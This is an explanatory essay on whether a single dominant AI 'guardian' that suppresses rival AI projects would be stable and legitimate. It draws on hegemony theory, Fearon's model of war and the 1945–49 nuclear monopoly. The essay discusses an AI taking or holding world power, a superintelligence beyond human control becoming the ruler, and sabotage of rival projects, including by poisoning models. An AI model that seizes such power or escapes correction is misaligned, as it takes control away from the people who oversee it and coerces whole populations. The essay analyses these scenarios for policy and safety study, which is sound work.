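# Would a single AI guardian that suppresses rival AI projects stay stable and legitimate?

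## What a single AI guardian would be, and what hegemony theory says

An AI guardian is a proposed dominant AI system that would prevent everyone else from building AI that could rival it or cause a catastrophe. Writers on the long-term risks of AI have discussed versions of the idea since the early 2000s. Most of them have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. A guardian may have a holder, meaning a company, state, coalition or group of people that commands it, or it may run on goals that its builders fixed in advance, with nobody in command afterwards.

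The proposal raises questions of stability (would the arrangement last?) and legitimacy (would other people accept it, and should they?). Nobody has built a guardian, so there is no direct evidence on either. The closest evidence comes from international relations, where scholars have argued for half a century about hegemons, which are states strong enough to set and enforce the main rules among states without governing the others directly.

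### Why one project could be enough

The argument for a guardian is that if one unsafe AI project anywhere could bring catastrophe on everyone, a careful developer does not make anyone safe, and someone has to stop every unsafe project. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, contains the simplest version. Chips for training AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build something lethal. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Restraint among the leading actors therefore only delays the danger, unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. Building a weak, harmless AI does not help, because others can still build a strong one.

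The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the number of projects. If each of n projects independently has a probability p of causing the catastrophe, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent and a hundred projects, this is about 63 percent. If ten projects withdraw, it is still about 60 percent. The numbers are invented, and real projects are not independent because they copy one another's methods, but partial restraint does little to reduce the risk in any model of this form.

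The argument depends on two premises. The first is that advanced AI is dangerous enough for p to matter. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is near one extreme, predicting an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Opinion in the field is more divided. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, and a 2023 review that found no grounds for great confidence either way about how large the danger is. This evidence is enough reason to take the argument seriously, but it is far from settling it.

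The other premise is that nobody could contain a dangerous AI once it existed. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect the world from a bad one, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs with the necessary means, and resources run short. Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* takes the opposite view, that safety comes from giving almost everyone access to powerful AI so that many systems check each other. If Naam is right, one failure would not be enough to cause a catastrophe, and most of the case for a guardian fails. Both views are forecasts about weapons and defences that do not exist yet, and this premise is probably the weakest part of the whole argument.

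Someone can accept both premises without wanting a guardian. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) separates local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. It sorts global solutions into four groups: no AI at all, one AI that prevents the others, a net of AIs that police each other, and humans who merge with AI. Miotti (2026) supports the first approach in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and wants governments to impose a ban soon. But Turchin and colleagues doubt that a worldwide ban could work without a powerful global government. If they are right, a ban also needs an enforcer, and its supporters disagree with supporters of a guardian mainly about who or what that enforcer should be.

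### The main proposals

The broadest concept is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify, and so could a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve.

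Bostrom defines a singleton by the power it has, whether or not it uses that power. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise remain almost undetectable in daily life. A guardian with a very narrow task would still be a singleton if it had the power to take on more. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. When one state adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, but he warns that none of these remedies would work under a bad singleton. He adds that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable.

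The fullest specification of a guardian comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. He imagines a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans exceed apes, with connections to surveillance systems worldwide, online and in the physical world. It would control a massive contingent of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of people's homes. Its builders would give it an explicit set of goals:

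- a strong inhibition against changing those goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and practical scarcity;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do the rest;
- a strong inhibition against acts that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
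- openness to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel wants the Nanny to delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence and technology begin to advance at a runaway pace, so that people have time to work out how to bring about a good one. The Nanny is meant to be temporary, but it would hand control to another AI, so the handover would not obviously return power to people. Until then, it must allow research into its successor while suppressing everything else of comparable power. Goertzel describes the Nanny's 200-year term as somewhat arbitrary and suggests relaunching it if the hard problems remain unsolved. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), the journal version, includes a design that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

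The physicist Max Tegmark described a more modest machine in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. His gatekeeper, as Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises it, is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as it can. Humans have helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and cyborgs exist, but technological progress goes no further. Tegmark also lists a scenario called "1984", in which a human-led surveillance state, rather than a machine, enforces a similar prohibition by banning certain AI research.

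Unlike the others, which are regimes, a "pivotal act" is an event. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are bad ones. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. A joker that stopped all aces from ever appearing would be momentous but not necessarily good, and a permanent gatekeeper is roughly like this joker. One candidate for a pivotal act is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a while and with acceptable collateral damage. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn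 all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power the task needs. He thinks nothing weak enough to be safe would be enough. Other writers object to even intending to perform such an act.

It is doubtful that one pivotal act would be enough. Factories can make new chips, and Turchin and colleagues say that after destructive measures in general, the problem would probably return once industry recovered. The people who carry out the act must therefore finish something better in the limited time it gives them, or someone has to repeat it. Standing ready to repeat it indefinitely amounts to running a guardian.

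Turchin and colleagues collect these ideas in their "One AI" group and add several more. In one branch, the first advanced AI seizes power, or gives it to its owner, through military means, commercial success or exceptional negotiating skill. In the other, a collective effort builds the Nanny, for example through an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. They also borrow a distinction between a proactive AI, which prevents other AIs from being created, and a reactive one, which only limits the harm they can do. And they grade the Nanny by intelligence. The lowest grade is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. The next grades are an AI that relies on vast stored knowledge and a police force of many narrow AIs, and the highest is Goertzel's own version. One odd variant puts a digital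 copy of a human mind in charge as an "AI king".

States appear most clearly as holders in the "dominance doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Its adherents expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. That actor could then forcibly stop every other AI programme. Some adherents would rather offer rivals a deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, would have the United States wait until its victory is clear, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for non-proliferation. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) describes a strategy for those who want the first singleton to be a good one. They would work on alignment during the race and give up only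 as much safety as winning requires. Millidge notes that uncertainty during the race makes that amount very hard to judge.

| Proposal | Who commands it | What it forbids | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton, in Bostrom's sense | A public, a dictator, or a machine acting for itself | Threats to its supremacy, and anything else it chooses | Possibly for ever |
| AI Nanny, as Goertzel describes it | Nobody after launch | Technologies that threaten its goals | 200 years, with an option to renew |
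| Tegmark's gatekeeper | Nobody after launch | A second superintelligence | For ever |
| Pivotal act | Whoever built the AI | Hostile superintelligence | One act, perhaps with temporary effects |
| Joint Nanny, in Turchin and colleagues | States together | Dangerous or self-improving AI | Open |
| Dominance doctrine, in Amadori and colleagues | One state or a coalition | All rival AI programmes | Perhaps for ever |

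The three features are surprisingly independent. The gatekeeper forbids the least and lasts the longest, while Goertzel's Nanny has a broad mandate and an end date. Even a narrow prohibition can require broad powers. To be sure that nobody is building a second superintelligence, the gatekeeper would have to monitor every large computing facility on Earth, much as the Nanny would. Whether a guardian has a holder matters most for how it could go wrong. A small group can turn a guardian with a holder to its own ends, while nobody is in a position to correct a guardian without one.

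### Goertzel's five premises

Goertzel is unusual among these writers in setting out his argument as numbered premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can in practice halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and to head off disasters.
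4. An AI Nanny is a much easier technical problem than an AI that would reliably launch a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and Goertzel calls them likely but not certain. Premise 5 is a value judgement, and it explains why he wants a nanny when others would settle for a permanent ban. A reader who does not share it could accept everything else and choose the gatekeeper.

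For premise 1, Goertzel argues that if the United States stopped work on AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. More recent work weakens this argument, at least for AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine the assumption that a pause runs against a state's own interest. It finds that a moratorium is possible when the expected cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. This result comes from a model, and it matters in practice only if leaders believe the cost is that high. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it, which is some evidence against the reaction Goertzel assumed.

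Premise 4 is the weakest of the empirical four. Goertzel sensibly argues that a system that isn't allowed to rewrite itself avoids the very hard problem of keeping its goals intact through radical self-improvement. But Turchin and colleagues report a criticism by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues themselves think a Nanny of Goertzel's strength would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. A weaker Nanny would be easier to build safely but less certain to be able to supervise research. There might be a level of strength at which it could be controlled and still do that job, but nobody has shown that there is.

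Even if all five premises hold, the argument doesn't establish how a Nanny would come to power. Goertzel concedes that installing one would require either a party that acts without asking permission or unprecedented cooperation among powerful governments, and he finds both routes conceivable. Turchin and colleagues consider the path to global power the main problem and think the Nanny doesn't solve it.

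### Hegemony and the supply of order

Hegemony lies between empire and world government. In a hegemony, states govern themselves, but one is strong enough to decide the main rules of trade, money and security among them and to punish defiance. An empire's ruling state governs other peoples by appointing their officials, collecting their taxes or dictating their laws. Under a world government, all states submit to the authority of common institutions. A gatekeeper that enforced one rule and left everything else alone would resemble a hegemon. Goertzel's Nanny, which reaches into people's homes and has a duty to end scarcity, looks more like a government.

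The best-known idea in the study of hegemony comes from the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, whose 1973 book *The World in Depression* traced the severity of the Great Depression partly to the lack of a leader with a dominant economy. Britain had become too weak to steady the world economy, and the United States was strong enough but unwilling. His reasoning rests on the idea of a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who contributed nothing. Since nobody can charge for such a benefit, each state prefers to let others provide it, and it may never be provided at all.

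A sufficiently large state escapes this trap. If a public good brings all states together a benefit B at a total cost C, a state whose share of the benefit is s gains from paying the entire cost itself whenever sB is greater than C. Suppose open sea lanes cost 10 and are worth 100. A state that receives a fifth of the benefit gets 20, so it will keep the lanes open even if every other state rides free. In a world of twenty equal states, each would get only 5, and none would act alone. On this view, order depends on a state large enough that its own share of the benefit exceeds the total cost. Robert Keohane later named this idea hegemonic stability theory.

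In Robert Gilpin's version of the theory, a hegemon emerges from a great war, writes rules that suit its own preferences, and wins consent partly by supplying public goods. After 1945 the United States did so through the Bretton Woods currency system, the World Bank and alliances such as NATO. Gilpin argued that the more decisive the victory, the more stable the order that follows, but he expected every hegemon to decline eventually. Christopher Layne adds that a hegemon must have the will to lead, and that other great powers must see the system as mutually beneficial.

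The evidence for the theory is thinner than its fame suggests. Its supporters rely mainly on British dominance in the nineteenth century, American dominance after 1945 and the disorder between the two. Three episodes are too few to separate the effect of hegemony from everything else that changed. Keohane himself argued in 1984 that states can sustain cooperation without a hegemon if they deal with each other repeatedly and can check who is cheating. Duncan Snidal similarly argued that smaller states may gain enough from an order to keep supporting it. In the sea-lane example, three of the twenty equal states would gain 15 between them, enough to cover the cost if they can hold each other to the bargain. However, the long American predominance after the Cold War surprised many scholars who had expected other states to combine against it. By 2009 even Layne, a balance-of-power scholar, conceded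 that the United States had so far avoided the fate of earlier hegemons.

For a guardian, the public good is the absence of catastrophic AI. Economists call this a weakest-link good, because the worst performer sets the level for all. Extra care at one laboratory cannot make up for recklessness at another, whereas a rich navy can protect sea lanes by patrolling more when others do nothing. Whoever supplies a weakest-link good has to change the behaviour of others, with payment or force, which makes Gilpin's enforcer a closer model than Kindleberger's generous leader. Willingness should be less of an obstacle than it was between the wars, because a state that believes the danger is real has its own survival at stake, so sB will exceed almost any C. But this holds for several large states at once, and each of them may prefer a guardian of its own.

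### Two senses of legitimacy

Layne's remark that others must see the order as beneficial relates to legitimacy, which has two easily confused meanings. Accepted legitimacy is the belief among a ruler's subjects that they ought to obey. Researchers can measure it, for instance with surveys or by observing whether people comply when punishment is unlikely. The right to rule is a moral justification for holding power over others, regardless of what they believe, so surveys can't establish it.

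Tegmark's scenarios show how far accepted legitimacy can diverge from a right to rule. In the scenario that Conn lists as "Benevolent Dictator", everyone knows that an AI runs society, and most people think this is good. The AI has accepted legitimacy, but whether it has a right to rule remains open. Another of his AIs hides so well that many humans doubt it exists. It may or may not have a right to rule, but people can hardly feel a duty to obey a ruler they do not know about. The same is true of the undetectable singleton that Bostrom describes. Goertzel's safeguard, which inhibits the AI Nanny from acts that a large majority would oppose if they knew about them, fits neither sense of legitimacy well, because the Nanny predicts what people would think and never has to ask them.

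Acceptance also affects stability, because a ruler whose subjects comply willingly needs less force. John Ruggie argued that the order after 1945 depended on support as well as American power, and that governments won this support with social policies that softened the effects of open markets. If that is right, a human hegemon needs acceptance for practical reasons as well as moral ones. Whether a guardian would have the same practical need depends on how much it relies on people.

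### Where the comparison weakens

Every hegemon so far has relied on people, such as sailors, tax collectors, inspectors and allied ministers, who could refuse to carry out its policy, desert or demand something in return. A guardian might need few such people. Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny would have robots, and Amadori and colleagues list autonomous drone swarms and the automation of key industries among the capabilities that adherents of the dominance doctrine expect. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as large human bureaucracies. A new guardian would probably still depend on human staff for some time, because its robots would have to be manufactured. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production.

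AI can also copy itself. A state needs many years to train a good inspector or diplomat, whereas a guardian with spare chips could immediately run another copy of its best one. Rendall and colleagues observe that AIs could thus become far more numerous than humans, as well as more powerful. A guardian that has to watch the whole world would therefore avoid the shortage of competent and loyal staff that has long constrained rulers. However, identical copies are likely to make identical mistakes.

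Past hegemons grew rich on techniques that others eventually learned, which eroded their lead. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect a lead in AI to grow instead once AI does most AI research, because the best system would then improve fastest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise allows that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one, but calls the technical possibility of a decisive strategic advantage deeply uncertain. Ordinary compounding would not widen the lead proportionally. If capability doubles every six months for everybody, a follower who starts a year behind stays a year behind, at a quarter of the leader's level. The ratio widens only if growth speeds up as capability rises, or if the leader holds the follower back. Espionage could also shrink any lead. Goertzel's Nanny is designed with an inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence, so it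 gives up the advantage of faster self-improvement and can stay ahead only by holding everyone else back.

The largest difference is that a guardian may be outside human control. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy, the condition in which no authority stands above states, into hierarchy, and that a superintelligence beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". The dominance doctrine rules this out by assuming that the operators stay in control. In Kindleberger's account, a hegemon keeps supplying order because it profits from the order more than anyone else does, and it stops when the profit is gone. That explanation does not carry over to a machine with fixed goals, which would not stop just because enforcement had become expensive. States also could not bargain with it by threatening its trade or its prosperity.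 Whether it went on supplying order would depend on the goals its builders had managed to give it.

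## Gaining a dominant position without provoking a war

In Gilpin's account, a hegemon gains its position by winning a great war. Anyone who builds a guardian would presumably want the position without the war. The danger would come before the guardian was secure, when rivals had realised what its builders were doing and could still stop them. A rival that expects to be powerless in two years has a reason to attack this year, in what scholars call a preventive war, even if it would much prefer peace.

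### Why rational states might fight

War is a puzzle if leaders are rational, because it destroys things both sides value. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by Fearon that much of the later literature builds on, showed that some bargain should always be better for both sides than war. Suppose one state has a 70 percent chance of winning, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. Any split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 percent leaves both better off than war.

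States miss such bargains in part because they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. In 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan partly because they underrated its army. Japan's government was willing to make a deal but could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. AI could make this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a crisis unaware that cyberattacks had already compromised its forces.

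The other reason, which matters more for a guardian, is the commitment problem. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. A leader may promise its rival a decent share of future power and wealth, but the rival knows that once the leader is dominant, it can take that share back at little risk. The problem arises even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and neither enjoys fighting. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

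Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have liked to calm them by promising restraint in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had every reason to break the promise, so it wasn't worth making. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war. That weaker claim is probably a better guide to what a race for AI could do.

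A similar problem arises when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. If a guardian's holder told other states to close their AI projects, each state that complied would likewise be less able to resist the next demand. Powell (2006) argues that the various commitment problems share the same basic mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so fast that concessions today cannot make up for it.

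### A worked example

Suppose that a leader and a rival divide something worth 1 each year, such as territory, trade or influence. Both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so next year's stake is worth 0.9 today, the following year's 0.81, and so on. The stakes from all years together are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. If they fight today, the rival wins with probability 0.3, and the winner takes everything from then on. War is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the rival, minus the cost of fighting, c.

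Now suppose that the leader will be unbeatable from next year. To keep the peace, it can at most give the rival this year's entire stake, worth 1. After that the leader can take everything, so peace is worth at most 1 to the rival. The rival does better by attacking if c is less than 2.

All the later years together are worth 9, so if the rival could instead count on a fifth of the stake in each of them, peace would be worth 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The rival would then do better by going to war only if its losses from fighting were less than 0.2.

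| Outcome | Worth to the rival | Worth to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 3 minus its costs | 7 minus its costs |
| Peace, with nothing for the rival after this year | 1 | 9 |
| Peace, with a guaranteed fifth for the rival | 2.8 | 7.2 |

The leader also prefers the guaranteed bargain to war. But a year later, it can expect 8 from keeping the bargain and 10 from breaking it. Unless something outside the leader's control enforces the guarantee, the rival has to treat the second row as its real alternative to war.

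A rival may start a preventive war even if its position wouldn't otherwise collapse. Let p₁ be the leader's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from next year, δ the discount factor, and c the rival's losses from fighting. As long as the rival stays strong enough to keep some share, Fearon's condition for preventive war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 1, and the rival's chance of winning now is 0.3, which makes war worth 2 to it. If its chance will fall to 0.25, peace is worth 2.35, because the leader's concession this year makes up for the decline. If its chance will fall to 0.15, peace is worth only 1.45, and the rival fights.

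The example assumes two states that know the odds, value a gamble at its average result, and expect a single war to settle everything. It also assumes that the leader is certain to become dominant. Suppose instead that the rival thinks this will happen with probability r, and that otherwise it will keep 0.3 a year. Peace is then worth 1 + 2.7(1 − r) to the rival, and if c is 1, it attacks only if r is above about 0.63. Doubt about whether dominance is possible can therefore prevent war without any promise from the leader.

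The rival's losses from war matter just as much. It would lose far more than 2 in a nuclear exchange, so in this example only a war that stayed limited could be worth starting. The example also leaves out sabotage, which would bring the rival smaller losses than war, and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. A rival that takes that possibility seriously has an extra reason to attack, because it might lose everything in peace too.

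### The Manhattan trap

The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds it, mainly because of commitment problems. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a similar argument against people who want the United States to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind racing: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive.

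On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, particularly if it could neutralise their nuclear weapons. They would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might hope to keep a cyber or conventional attack from escalating. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid this danger. Its rivals could fail to grasp what is at stake, which contradicts the assumptions. It could keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals could believe that they might win the race themselves, in which case its victory is far from assured.

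Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would bring military dominance can ignore the trap argument, but supporters of a guardian can't, because their plan requires dominance over everyone, including nuclear powers. They would also find it harder to present their project as harmless than a state that is only racing to build superintelligence, because a guardian's purpose is to stop everyone else's AI projects.

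Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to. They think states could verify restraint because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful when the most capable models are general-purpose commercial products. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds a trust dilemma under only some conditions. When two states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, the only stable outcome in its model is a race. Such a close race encourages carelessness. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the other state cuts corners to overtake it. By Fearon's logic, a clear lead also gives rivals a reason to attack.

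### Why an attack might not come

States may not behave as the model predicts. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state could reliably eliminate a rival's AI programme. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They find it hard to imagine either China or the United States doing this. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, also rate preventive attack as unlikely, though their estimate is at the low end of the range given by experts.

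In his essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. If he is right, rivals have much less to fear from a guardian, which removes most of the danger of war. But the guardian could not then compel a nuclear-armed state to close its AI projects, so there would be much less reason to want the position.

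Several of these current reasons for expecting peace could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think states might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The temptation would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at a runaway pace. Mistaken fears of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. A war could also begin for other reasons in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

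### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to create stability. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence, each great power would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to disable any that seemed likely to bring dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the possible steps, from cyberattacks and poisoning models to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat is believable, states avoid provocative projects and nobody has to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that such a regime would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

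*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that this kind of stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. Critics doubt that states can do either. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. A state that misjudges its rival's progress might attack unnecessarily or too late.

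Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) critique the proposal in detail in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three restates the critique's main objection, that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit the other's AI effort hard enough without nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

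Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that rivals would threaten sabotage anyway, and that the sensible policy is to add measures that make those threats stabilising. This is a good answer to anyone who expects rivals to be passive. It is less convincing against the RAND objection, because a state may badly want to stop a project and still have no way to do so short of war.

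Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make AI infrastructure more resilient, so that there is less to gain from attacking it. In the worked example, this would lower the rival's 0.3 chance of success. With c at 1, attack stops being worthwhile once that chance falls to 0.2. But protection good enough to defeat quiet sabotage may leave a determined rival with only violent options.

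If the threat of sabotage works, no state can build a guardian alone, and only a joint project that the other powers had accepted would survive.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It could have tried to make its lead permanent. Its leaders knew the lead would end, so the logic of preventive war applied to the stronger side.

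The American government first tried an agreement. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and every dangerous stage of nuclear work, leaving states only the safe activities. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an amended version that added punishments no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

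The Baruch Plan resembled a guardian run jointly by states, and it failed largely because the two sides disagreed over which would have to trust the other during the transition. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet alternative, the United States would have disarmed before it could check anyone else. A better order of steps might have helped, although Stalin wanted his own bomb and had little interest in foreign inspectors.

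Some people wanted to use force. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control. President Truman never adopted either idea, and in 1950 NSC-68, a major statement of American strategy, explicitly rejected preventive war.

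Military weakness was a large part of the reason. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. The Harmon report, a military study from May 1949, estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its army home.

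The government also thought it had more time. In mid-1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. An unprovoked attack also raised moral and political objections, and NSC-68 warned that many Americans would find it repugnant.

This case shows that a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon can be too weak to suppress a determined rival, and that a government may miss its chance to act because it misjudges how close the rival is to getting the weapon. A single case cannot show what a state with superintelligence would do. A guardian might have better intelligence about its rivals and far more usable force, which would remove the practical obstacles but not the moral ones. The Soviet Union did not attack during the monopoly either. It had good reason to expect to catch up, which is the third of Katzke and Futerman's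 ways to avoid war.

### How large today's leads are

Nobody in AI has anything like a four-year monopoly. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because companies have stronger models that they have not released, and public scores may misstate the true gap. Both companies are American, so a tie between them is little evidence of how far one state leads another. The best openly downloadable models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months.

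Short leads make preventive war less likely for now, because a rival a few months behind can hope to catch up. They also mean that nobody is close to being able to impose a guardian. The danger would return if a lead started to grow quickly, and rivals might then have only weeks or months to decide whether to attack. It is also uncertain how much power a technical lead brings. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers how AI at the level of a capable human might reduce the influence of the United States or China as well as increase it.

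### Reassuring rivals in advance

If war comes from promises that nobody can believe, a leader could try to make its promises more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. It identifies two obstacles. Incentives that restrain a state today may matter little once it has overwhelming power. The people in charge may also be replaced, or the prospect of dominance may change what they want.

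Spending money to show good intentions does not work well. An aggressive leader has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would willingly spend the same amount and wait. Penalties for breaking a promise are more useful, but only if they exceed the gains from breaking it. In the worked example, taking back the rival's fifth would bring the leader 0.2 a year for ever, worth 2 at that time, so the penalty would have to be at least 2. For a dominant state, damage to its reputation is unlikely to be a penalty that large. Its voters may not mind broken promises to foreign adversaries, and other states may have no way to punish it.

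The paper's nearer-term measures are modest, and it recommends combining them:

- regular diplomacy about how the United States would use advanced AI;
- respect for other states' sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI systems should behave;
- officials with a record of restraint in the use of force;
- closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes.

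Some could backfire. New rules for weapons derived from AI might suggest to rivals that such weapons were near.

More ambitious mechanisms would limit what the leader can do. It could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that work only in response to aggression, or systems that automatically disable key assets after a first strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that an aggressive leader might take the chips back by force, deceive the sensors, or build new AI without the constraints. Rivals would also need to be sure that the leader had no secret data centres, which would require intrusive inspection.

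Unlike an ordinary leader, a guardian must be able to shut down a hidden AI project on a rival's territory, so it could not accept a lock that kept all its weapons out of that territory. Its builders would have to allow it to use force against forbidden AI projects but for no other purpose, and rivals would have to believe that this limit would hold. A guardian without a holder might help, since nobody could later order it to exceed the limit. But rivals would then have to verify the goals of a machine they did not build, and no reliable method for doing that exists yet.

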